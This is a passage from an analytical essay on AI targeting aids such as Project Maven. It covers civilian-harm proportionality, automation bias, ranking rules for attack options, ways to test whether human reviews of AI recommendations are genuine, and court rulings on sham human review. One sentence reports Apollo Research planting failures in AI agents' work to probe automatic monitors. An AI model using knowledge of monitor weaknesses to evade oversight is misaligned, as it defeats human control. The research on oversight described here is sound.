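|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

The experts understood the principle but did not agree on a number. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the more valuable target, which the public did not reliably do. But even the middle half of the academics' limits for the headquarters varied by a factor of ten, and a few officers gave answers so large that the officers' mean was above 11,000 deaths.

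Nationality mattered more than an academic's field or an officer's combat experience, neither of which explained the spread. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* reports large differences between Americans and others, among both academics and officers, with Israeli officers tolerating fewer deaths than American ones. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, a study of how legal experts judge proportionality, concludes that their judgments depend jointly on the facts of the case and on their own policy preferences, which suggests one reason why equally competent people diverge.

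Whether a strike with 100 expected deaths goes ahead may depend on who is on duty. Advocates of computation see this inconsistency as a weakness of human judgment, since a program would at least treat like cases alike. *Unreliable Protection* (2020), the English version of the study, casts doubt on whether the proportionality principle reliably protects civilians even when armies try to obey it.

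Opponents can reply that the experiment shows no value of p represents what experts think, so whoever programs it imposes one contested view on every strike. This seems the better reading. Because humans disagree, some officers will refuse a strike that others would approve, and their refusal can start an argument. A program with p set too high repeats the same mistake many times without anyone objecting. Coalitions would also have to decide whose p to use, and American and Israeli officers apparently favor noticeably different values.

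But the disagreement has limits. Of the academics who gave a number for the headquarters, about three quarters would permit at least 50 deaths and about three quarters would permit no more than 500. Most of them would accept an attack expected to kill five people and reject one expected to kill 5,000. Software could usefully flag attacks with expected deaths far above the range in which experts differ, but within that range a person has to decide and give reasons.

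The participants also had to come up with a maximum after reading a short description, whereas a commander judges one particular plan with advisers present. People who can't agree on a maximum might agree more often about a concrete strike, but they might also agree less often, because in a real war they would dispute the facts as well.

Amichai Cohen, a lawyer at the Israel Democracy Institute, concludes that armies should concentrate on the process before an attack and on investigating the harm afterwards. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, questions whether experts can offer any practical guidance on numbers, and suggests using virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Both proposals make the quality of the deliberation more important, and an officer can't deliberate well if the targeting aid gives only a number, such as "6".

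### Did early Maven reduce civilian deaths?

Supporters of targeting aids often argue that better information reduces civilian deaths. A Palantir spokesperson told reporters in November 2026 that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, looked for signs of such protection in the system's first years and found none.

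During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in October 2019, Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat, who said he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press, lost his right arm, and both friends died. The software had correctly found a vehicle, but the commander could not learn from that who was in it or where they were going.

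The study's main evidence comes from Somalia, where American forces began to use Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures for the two years on either side of that date. These figures cover all strikes attributed to the United States, whether or not Maven was involved.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
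| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase, roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 additional deaths. With so few strikes, the shift from 1 in 7 to just over 1 in 5 could be due to chance.

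The figures cannot establish that Maven caused either change. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule that strikes required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Any of these could have produced the same figures without Maven. Bot Mutiny notes that the article itself calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

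The study is more useful for testing the opposite claim, that Maven made strikes markedly safer. If it did, the effect was too small to offset that of the looser rules in these figures, and Maven's supporters have published nothing that would show it. The result is also weak evidence about the Maven of 2026. According to Manson's book, the first models detected objects correctly less than 30 percent of the time in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent.

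The Pentagon could do much to settle the question with records that only it can compile. These would show, for each strike, whether Maven contributed, how many civilian deaths the staff expected and how many a later inquiry found. The military rejected Barakat's claim over the attack on his vehicle and has never released the results of its second review.

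## Alternatives and the evidence against attacking

Even a proportionate attack breaches Article 57 if another practicable weapon or method would have spared civilians. ICRC (2020) calls the ban on excessive harm absolute, while the duty to choose less harmful means covers only feasible precautions. An attacker therefore cannot excuse excessive harm by arguing that no better option was practicable.

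The same article covers the choice between targets. For example, an attacker might be able to stop the same trains for about as long by destroying either a bridge in a town or an embankment in open country.

Nobody can comply with these duties without knowing the alternatives. At Kunduz, the pilots had to suggest the low pass themselves. An officer whose screen shows one plan with "approve" and "reject" buttons can ask whether that plan is excessive but cannot compare it with others.

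### Four options for one target

Suppose that fighters repair rocket launchers in a workshop beside a market, which is crowded by day and closed at night.

| Option | Chance of destroying the workshop | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 90% | 8 |
| Strike now with a smaller weapon | 85% | 3 |
| Strike at night | 75% | 1 |
| Keep watching | None yet | None from an attack |

Even if eight deaths would not be excessive, a commander would struggle to justify the first option unless the smaller weapon is scarce or out of range. The smaller weapon lowers the chance of success by five percentage points and spares five people on average. The choice between the smaller weapon and the night strike is closer. Waiting for night spares two more people but lowers the chance of success by another ten points, and the fighters may put a launcher back into use before dark. A reasonable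 commander could probably choose either of these two options, with a reason.

The five-point gap between the first two options may also be due to chance if the success rates come from only a few dozen earlier strikes.

The attacker can also plan to try again the next night if the first night strike fails, an option that software comparing only single strikes would not show. If the two attempts are independent and the workshop stays where it is, the chance of success is 1 − 0.25² ≈ 94%, with 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25 expected deaths. This plan is more likely to succeed than an immediate strike and has fewer expected deaths. Even if there is a 50 percent chance that the fighters move out after a failed first attempt, the plan succeeds about 84 percent of the time, nearly as often as the smaller weapon, with little more than a third of the expected deaths.

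The last row of the table needs more than a zero, because people can also die while the officer waits if the launchers are shelling a town. A useful entry would be: "Watching until dusk would show whether the market empties. About one launcher a day returns to use. There is a 5% chance that the workshop moves." The officer can then compare waiting with the strikes.

### The rule behind the ranking

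A system that ranks these options by success alone and shows only the top one will show the immediate strike, although other ranking rules would put other options first.

| Ranking rule | Option at the top |
|---|---|
| Highest chance of success | Strike now |
| Highest chance of success, excluding strikes with more than 10 expected deaths | Strike now |
| Fewest deaths, with at least an 80% chance of success | Smaller weapon |
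| Fewest deaths, with at least a 70% chance of success | Night strike |
| Fewest deaths | Keep watching |

The second rule has the same fault as the casualty thresholds described earlier. If two strikes both pass, nothing in the rule makes the software rank one that would kill three people above one that would kill eight.

A developer could instead combine the two figures in one score:

score = chance of success in percentage points − *w* × expected deaths

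Here *w* is the number of points of success that sparing one person is worth under the rule. The immediate strike wins if *w* is below 1, the smaller weapon wins if it is between 1 and 5, and the night strike wins if it is between 5 and 75. Whoever sets *w* at 0.5 has decided, for every later strike, that sparing five people is not worth five points of success. An officer who sees only the winning option cannot know that someone made that decision.

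Klare reports, from a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief, that Maven generates courses of action that include attack vectors and munitions. These are the means and methods that Article 57 governs. The public does not know how Maven ranks the courses of action, or whether the ranking counts danger to civilians. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, warn that developers may optimise such systems for technical performance instead of legal compliance. They add that system architectures rarely include safeguards for proportionality and harm estimates, and doubt that including them is technically possible. Comparing two weapons by expected deaths is easier, though, because the software does not have to decide how many deaths are excessive.

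One line might be enough to disclose the rule: "Sorted by chance of success. Civilian deaths not counted. Two practicable options hidden." The display should also show who set the rule and let the officer sort by harm. A better design would hide an option only if another is at least as good on both chance of success and expected civilian deaths, and better on one of them. It could hide a larger bomb with an 88 percent chance of success and 12 expected deaths, because the immediate strike is more likely to succeed and would be expected to kill fewer civilians. It could list the remaining options from least to most harmful, so that an officer who moves down the list needs a reason for each step.

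### How pilots used a ranked list

An experiment with airline pilots suggests how much a ranking can influence professionals. In *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), 32 pilots chose an alternative airport in three simulated emergencies. They were split into four groups of eight. The first group had a plain table of airports, and the second had a table with up to three ranked recommendations. The third had coloured hints about possible problems at each airport, both before and during the emergency, and the fourth had both hints and recommendations.

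In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the system recommended Hanover. It did not account for the many other Hamburg flights that would also divert to Hanover and fill the airport. Six of the eight pilots who had recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with four with hints, three with both and one of the eight with the plain table. The groups were small, and only the difference between the recommendation and plain-table groups was statistically significant.

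The experimenters had told the pilots that the AI considered nothing outside the table, but most of the recommendation group still overlooked traffic. A targeting display that shows only a general notice, such as "other factors may apply", will probably do no better. From a specific notice, such as "market opening hours not checked", the officer learns what to look for.

The order of airports and the colour of markings influenced pilots even when the system made no recommendation. In a medical emergency, most pilots who were given only hints considered just the first airport in their table. The software had sorted the table by flying time, which was sensible for a heart attack. In the Hamburg scenario, however, the system marked slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots were less inclined to choose those airports although they thought the runways were fine.

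Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked exactly what the system counted, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it recommended a certain airport. A targeting officer might similarly ask whether "three deaths" includes shoppers in the market.

The pilots could also edit the criteria behind the recommendations. Some relaxed them until their favourite airport ranked first, then took the ranking as confirmation of their choice. An officer could do the same with *w*, so the software should record every change to the ranking rule.

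### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

Ranking attacks is premature if the workshop is not a military objective. Most aids that give explanations list only the reasons for their recommendation, so an officer must look elsewhere for reasons against it.

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a different design called *evaluative AI*. The software helps narrow down the possible answers, then gives evidence for and against whichever one the user wants to examine. It does not need to recommend any of them. In Miller's example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions reduces seven possible diseases to three, and the doctor explores which features of the lesion fit each.

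Applied to the workshop, such a display might look like this.

| Hypothesis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters repair launchers here | Two launchers drove in on Monday | No launcher seen since; no guards |
| Civilian garage | Taxis enter and leave daily | The launchers on Monday |
| Civilian garage that fighters used once | The launchers left after an hour; taxis returned on Tuesday | An informant reports spare rocket parts inside |

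A label reading "military workshop, 87" would not bring the third hypothesis to mind. If that hypothesis is true, destroying the building may no longer offer any military advantage.

Miller draws on a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees quickly settled on an answer and then looked for evidence against it. Experienced officers can therefore use their first impressions, provided the software makes them easy to test.

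Miller proposes evaluative AI only for fairly important decisions that people make rarely and have time to explore. He also concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. Evaluative AI does not supply values, so the commander would still have to weigh the deaths against the military advantage.

### What tests of evaluative AI found

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) ran the first controlled comparison. They weighted each piece of evidence by the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the measure used earlier for informants' reports. A positive weight supports a hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it.

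In the experiment, 302 people judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no answer. The AI was wrong on half the questions. When it was wrong, the first group chose the same answer as the AI in 74 percent of cases and the second group did so in 53 percent. When it was right, the first group chose a different answer in 18 percent of cases and the second in 24 percent. Both groups took about 18 minutes.

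Whether this is an improvement depends on how often the aid is wrong. The table applies the same rates to more accurate aids and counts every case where someone agreed with a wrong answer or disagreed with a right one.

| Share of the AI's answers that are wrong | Errors with a recommendation | Errors with evidence only |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 46% | 39% |
| 24% | 31% | 31% |
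| 10% | 23% | 27% |

With a good aid, withholding the recommendation could therefore cause more errors than it prevents. But the table treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Agreeing that a civilian garage is military may kill people, while doubting a correct label often leads only to another look. If the first error counts at least three times as much as the second, the evidence display is the better choice even when the aid is wrong only 10 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a better aid, which is doubtful because people become less careful when an aid has a good record.

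Evidence can also mislead. On one question, the evidence pointed most strongly to the wrong price, and everyone in the follow-up group who saw it chose that price. An officer who sees a stale image listed under "evidence for" can be misled in the same way.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from the evaluative format when 375 people estimated whether strangers earned more than the median income. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups, and the evaluative group had the worst average score. That group also took about 52 seconds per decision, against 41 for people without help. The AI was only slightly better than unaided participants, so it could not have helped much in any format. The evidence was also hidden behind two buttons, and only 63 percent of the evaluative group opened all of it in every round. Evidence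 against an attack should therefore be on the first screen.

More recent studies examine how people reach their decisions. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes one clinical case in which evaluative AI guided attention without forcing a recommendation, though one description cannot show that decisions improved. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone and others used an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they answered "yes". This threshold fell most, by 0.34 on the study's scale, when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence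 as those who worked alone.

Suppose that a targeting reviewer approves 50 of every 100 real targets and 16 of every 100 civilian objects. Lowering the reviewer's threshold by 0.34 would raise these figures to about 63 and 25. If the reviewer saw equal numbers of targets and civilian objects, overall accuracy would rise only from 67 to 69 percent, but the number of civilian objects approved would rise by about half. A military that measured only accuracy would see a small improvement and miss that increase.

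People who knew more about the word task did better at it, but their thresholds shifted just as much as other people's. All the participants were laypeople, so the result does not show how intelligence officers would behave, but it gives armies a reason to count wrongly approved civilian objects separately from missed targets.

### When explanations help

Militaries may want to keep the recommendation and add an explanation. Some experiments found that adding explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

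By that measure, "two launchers entered at 06:40 on Monday", with the video clip attached, is a good explanation because an officer can check it in seconds. An officer could check "activity consistent with military logistics" only by redoing the analysis, so it is a poor explanation.

Fluent text can also draw attention away from the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could open two source documents on the same screen, and called them the most useful information in every condition. They used the documents less often when the AI also gave a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents. If officers behave similarly, those who trust a recommendation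 most will be the least likely to watch the video.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Another approach makes people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's answer. Researchers call this and similar steps *cognitive forcing*. Miller summarises experiments in which such steps slightly reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them less than any other design.

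Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own view. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who read an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to use that advice, even though the AI was more accurate. An officer who has already written "no civilians" might dismiss a correct warning that families live next door. The targeting aid should therefore show warnings about civilians at once and withhold only its recommendation to attack until the officer has decided.

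The benefit also varies with the setting. *AI Watchdog* reports that forcing steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But three such steps failed to reduce bias among 373 people who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among those less inclined to effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which forcing steps may have worsened automation bias. Deciding first also gave only weak protection in the drone experiment.

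Aircrews already use a version of this method. A pilot in Zhang and colleagues' study said that a captain should not name a preferred airport too early, because the first officer will then simply agree. A targeting cell could do the same without new software by having a second analyst describe the building before anyone reads out its label.

Deciding before the software does may help an officer more with choosing how to attack than with identifying the target. If the officer lists possible methods first, the software's options can be added to the list, which can improve it without giving either source priority. For example, the officer may suggest attacking on a Friday, knowing that the market is closed then, and the software may add a smaller weapon carried by another aircraft.

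### Are people and AI better together?

Militaries often assume that a person with a good aid will outperform either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
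| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People working with AI usually did better than people working alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. There was a loss on decision tasks (−0.27) and a gain on tasks in which people created something (+0.19), though the gain was not statistically significant. Adding explanations or confidence figures made no significant difference.

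In one of the pooled tasks, identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In another, spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI alone 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. To explain such results, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the machine.

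Later evidence is mixed on some points. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the average loss disappeared when the 2024 analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to review 420 more recent papers on generative AI and again found that combinations of people and AI beat people alone (+0.53) but not the better of people or AI alone (−0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but that finding is exploratory because the studies with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

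These averages give some support to letting a sufficiently accurate system decide alone on a narrow question such as "Is this vehicle a tank?", but not on whether a smaller weapon is good enough or whether eight deaths are too many. The experiments could not have scored those last two judgments, because they have no answer key. The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this too is only an association. For the workshop, software could search for options and estimate their effects, while the officer decides which are practicable and whether the attack justifies the expected harm.

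### Time, invented options and skipped steps

Comparing options takes time. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who received only a recommendation. An extra 20 seconds on each of 1,000 targets would add about five and a half hours of work, a small addition to the 500 reviewer-hours assumed earlier. But the participants were judging word puzzles, which is much simpler than comparing air strikes, so the actual increase would be larger.

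Preparation can shorten decisions. In the medical emergency, pilots who had used the hints during normal flight and then received recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner than those who had recommendations alone, though the difference fell just short of the usual level of statistical significance. Many of the faster pilots had already worked out where they would land. Planners can likewise compare weapons and times for a fixed target when they add it to the list, then check on the day whether anything has changed. When a launcher is about to fire, there may be time to consider only two options.

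A system that must always offer alternatives may invent them. It could propose a night strike when no aircraft is free, or a weapon that the force does not have. Planners could also add an option with 20 expected deaths to make one with eight look moderate. Each option should therefore show whether the weapon and aircraft are available and when someone last confirmed this. If nobody has checked, the display should read "availability unknown" and keep the option, because a phone call may establish that it is practicable.

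A military might also worry that a recorded alternative will help the victims' lawyers. Hiding it would be a poor defence, since the duty to take feasible precautions applies whether or not the software displayed them. If the alternative was impracticable, a short note made at the time would help the state prove it.

A more persistent problem with forced steps is that people tire of them. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, and an officer who has to complete five boxes for an empty radar site will soon fill them in without thinking. The software could interrupt only when the officer selects an option more harmful than another practicable one. The night strike would then require nothing extra, while the immediate strike would bring up one question, "Why not the smaller weapon?" The answer "none in range before the launchers leave" would be enough if true. Staff may still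 learn to paste the same sentence under every strike, especially if nobody reads the answers.

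## How to test whether a human review was real

The number of the software's recommendations that officers rejected is a poor guide to whether their review was real. An outsider will probably ask for that number first, because nobody can tell judgment from rubber-stamping by reading a log of approvals.

### Two teams with the same rejection rate

Suppose two teams each review the same 200 recommendations. Testers have made 20 of them faulty on purpose, for example by moving a coordinate to the house next door or replacing last week's image with one from 2019. Each team rejects nine recommendations.

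| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations rejected | 9 of 200 (4.5%) | 9 of 200 (4.5%) |
| Faulty ones rejected | 5 of 20 (25%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Sound ones rejected | 4 of 180 (2.2%) | 8 of 180 (4.4%) |
| Faulty ones among those approved | 15 of 191 (7.9%) | 19 of 191 (9.9%) |
| d′ | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The last row is a standard measure of how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart, whatever their general readiness to say no:

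d′ = z(share of faulty items rejected) − z(share of sound items rejected)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone who rejects recommendations at random scores 0, so Team B's score means its review added almost nothing. Of the recommendations Team B approved, 9.9 percent were faulty, compared with 10 percent if it had approved everything.

A test this small leaves a lot of uncertainty. A team that catches 5 of 20 faults could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 9 to 49 percent, and a team that catches 1 of 20 could have a rate anywhere from almost zero to 25 percent. If two equally good teams caught six faults between them, the split would be five to one or more uneven about 18 percent of the time. The result therefore doesn't prove that Team A is better, but it does show that Team A wasn't guessing, because a team that picked nine recommendations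 at random would catch five or more of the faults only about once in 1,700 attempts. A unit could narrow the range by planting 20 faults a month for ten months. Catching 50 of the 200 would put the true rate between about 19 and 32 percent.

The rejection rate also depends on the software, because a careful team with an excellent aid should reject very little. Yet some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really deciding. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects that people often override algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which pushed up detention rates. An army could also make its reviews look independent by ordering staff to reject one recommendation in twenty, and the staff would reject the least important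 ones.

Staff can also inflate the detection rate by rejecting more of everything. In the model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026), staff who wrongly reject 5 percent of sound items catch 21.5 percent of errors, and staff who wrongly reject 20 percent catch 50.6 percent. Their ability to tell errors from sound items, measured by d′, is about 0.86 in both cases. A tester therefore has to report the false rejection rate along with the detection rate.

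### Planting errors

Other dangerous occupations test people with staged problems. American rules require every licensed reactor operator to pass an annual operating test and to practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where needed. The safety lab Apollo Research has planted failures in the work of AI agents to see what the automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the work after those monitors. It proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that both the software and the staff miss.

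A targeting recommendation passes through several people, so testers could plant an outdated target label at the analyst's stage and see whether it reaches the commander's approval. If it does, they can check who had the contrary evidence on screen and who had only a summary.

A false target planted to test reviewers could get people killed if it got onto the live list, so the platform would have to block any strike order on it. In wartime it would be safer to use copies of old cases. If someone has since established what was in the building, the reviewers' judgments can also be checked against that finding.

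Testers can plant only the faults they think of, and they need a right answer to check the reviewer's judgment against. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, warn that some duties, such as fairness, have no clear ground truth. Proportionality has none either, so testers can plant a clearly excessive attack but not a borderline one.

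A unit can pass the test by putting its best people on duty that day, or by asking testers to plant faults that anyone would notice. Even if the unit does neither, the test may overstate how well its staff usually review recommendations, because people who know that one recommendation in ten is faulty will look harder than people who have seen 200 correct ones in a row. Testers should therefore spread the faults thinly over ordinary shifts and keep the dates secret.

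### Changing one fact

Another test is to give two groups of officers files that differ in one detail. One group reads that a drone observed the workshop an hour ago, and the other reads that nobody has observed it for fifteen hours. If both groups approve the strike equally often, the age of the information had no visible effect on their decisions, whatever the officers say about its importance.

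Testers can also change details that should make no difference to the decision. If approvals rise when they add only the word "recommended" to a file, the officers are responding to the software's recommendation and not to the evidence.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgment in science, has the tester establish the right answer independently, introduce one known error, and compare how the AI performs under neutral conditions and when explicitly asked for an audit. Testers could make the same comparison with officers. Officers who find the error only when told to look for one have the skill but are not using it in daily work. More training would not help them much, but fewer targets per shift might.

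This test needs many participants. If 27 of 30 officers approve the original file, approvals of the altered file would have to fall to 19 or fewer for chance to be an unlikely explanation of the difference. The results also describe a group, so they cannot establish what a particular commander did on a particular night. Lawyers must also agree beforehand which facts should matter, because an officer who approves a strike with either two or twenty expected deaths may have ignored the number, or may think the target valuable enough to justify both. If staff know that testers always alter the date, they will learn to check little besides the date.

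### Reasons, minutes and clicks

Investigators usually arrive after a strike, when planting errors is no longer possible. They have to rely on traces of the review itself.

Written reasons are the most informative trace if they are specific. "Valid military target, confirmed by intelligence" would fit any file. A reviewer can test whether reasons are specific by giving colleagues the reasons and five files, and asking which file they belong to. If colleagues pick the right file only one time in five, they are guessing, and the reasons contain nothing about the case. Asking officers what would have made them refuse also helps. Even specific reasons may have played no part in an honest officer's decision, and a dishonest officer can have a language model draft reasons that cite details from the file. The record should therefore state who or what wrote the text, and whether it was written before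 the approval.

Review time is useful mainly for identifying reviews that were too short to be real. If the case against a target depended on three minutes of video and the officer approved after 20 seconds, the officer did not watch it all. A long review proves much less, because the officer may have left the file open without reading it. Shorter reviews are not always worse, and a reviewer's confidence does not show that the review was accurate. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. If an army responds to criticism by making every review last at least two minutes, officers can comply without examining the evidence.

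Counting the sources someone opened has a similar weakness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed them. A targeting officer might likewise open six images of a building, all taken before the fence went up. A better measure is whether the officer opened anything that could have contradicted the recommendation, but staff can easily fake that too once they know someone counts their clicks.

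### Comparing results with and without the aid

A military can also have two similar groups of officers judge similar cases, one with the software and one without. If the aided officers make the software's mistakes and the others don't, the aided review is not independent. If the aided officers catch more of the faults planted in the test cases without rejecting more sound targets, the software is helping.

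The comparison depends on the unaided group still being good at the job. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that can become cancer. After hospitals introduced an AI that points out such growths, doctors working without it found them in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent. The study was observational, so different patients or less effort could explain part of the drop. If doctors using the AI found growths in 30 percent of procedures, the AI would seem to add 7.6 percentage points compared with unaided doctors now, but only 1.6 compared with doctors before it was introduced. An army could make its targeting aid look valuable by first letting its analysts' skills decline, or by denying the unaided group the maps and logs they would normally use.

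Testing people only with the aid does not show how they perform when it fails. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with an excellent automatic checker catches 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works. It gives up routine practice because practice no longer seems worth the effort, and it catches only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. An organisation with a worse checker catches 86.8 percent while it works and 75 percent when it first fails. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but an officer who is supposed to notice a broken data feed is in the same position as an organisation whose checker has just failed.

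### The record an investigator needs

Each of these tests is easier to run and harder to manipulate if the platform keeps a good log. Such a log records both the history of the information about a target, described earlier, and the history of the review.

| What the log should hold | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| A copy of every screen as displayed, including which parts the user scrolled to | Whether a warning was visible or sat below the edge of the window |
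| Items linked to the target that the software did not display, and the rule that left them out | Whether the system held the aid agency's message about flour while the commander approved the strike |
| Who viewed each screen, in what role and with what training | Whether someone able to judge the evidence ever saw it |
| When each item was open, and for how long | Whether there was time to read it |
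| Every change to the target, weapon, timing, label or ranking rule, with the old value | Whether the review altered anything |
| The software version, threshold and settings | Whether a rerun gives the same recommendation |

Most existing arguments about a strike concern the second row, which ordinary logs omit. Software designers tend to record what a user did, but establishing what the user could not have known also requires a record of what the program withheld.

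Changes to a strike deserve as much attention as rejections. An officer who approves every target may still have saved many lives by often moving the strike to the night or choosing a smaller weapon.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. If each of 1,000 targets a day produced 20 screen images of two megabytes each, the log would grow by 40 gigabytes a day. The 38 days of the Iran campaign would take about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Secrecy is a better objection, because the log would be valuable to an enemy or a leaker. That is a reason to seal it and restrict who may open it. The unit under review should not hold the only copy.

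The law determines how long the log must be kept. In the Chora case, the court held that the military must keep the relevant information for as long as victims can sue, which is five years in the Netherlands according to Just Security. The judgment came 15 years after the bombing, so a claim has to suspend deletion of the log.

A log cannot prove that a reviewer thought about a warning, since the warning may be on the screen for a minute while the reviewer looks at the map. But a log can rule out some of what people might later claim about the review. Langer and colleagues worry that without standards set in advance, an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight as the best one possible.

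### What courts made of token reviews

Civil courts have already had to decide whether a human review was real in cases under European privacy law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company therefore has a reason to stage a human review by adding an employee to the process.

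Europe's data protection authorities foresaw sham human review. Their draft guidance said that companies could not avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement", which Privacy International (2017) noted with approval. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* gives the example of employees who rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data.

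In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Given that finding, the CJEU held that the score played a "determining role" and that producing it was itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the agency would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give one because it generally lacked the information.

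The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers in April 2023, when it ruled on four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. As BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* recounts, Uber said that software had flagged the drivers and that two members of its risk team had then examined other facts and made the decision. Its internal protocols required this. The court was not persuaded in the case of three drivers and overturned the lower court's finding. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, and nothing suggested that anyone had contacted the drivers. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's view that the intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", and that Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had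 no examples or figures of cases in which the team talked to a driver after a first warning before deciding. The fourth driver lost on this point because a personal interview had made real human intervention plausible enough.

Uber failed to show that the employees had done more than rubber-stamp decisions, much as the Dutch state failed to show why it had bombed the compound in Chora. The ruling does not establish that the employees did rubber-stamp them. An interview also proves little by itself, since a company can hold one after making up its mind.

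In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the Amsterdam rulings, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. People affected by a decision have no such right if a human formally makes it, even when an algorithm does the crucial work. This gives companies a second motive to put a human in the process.

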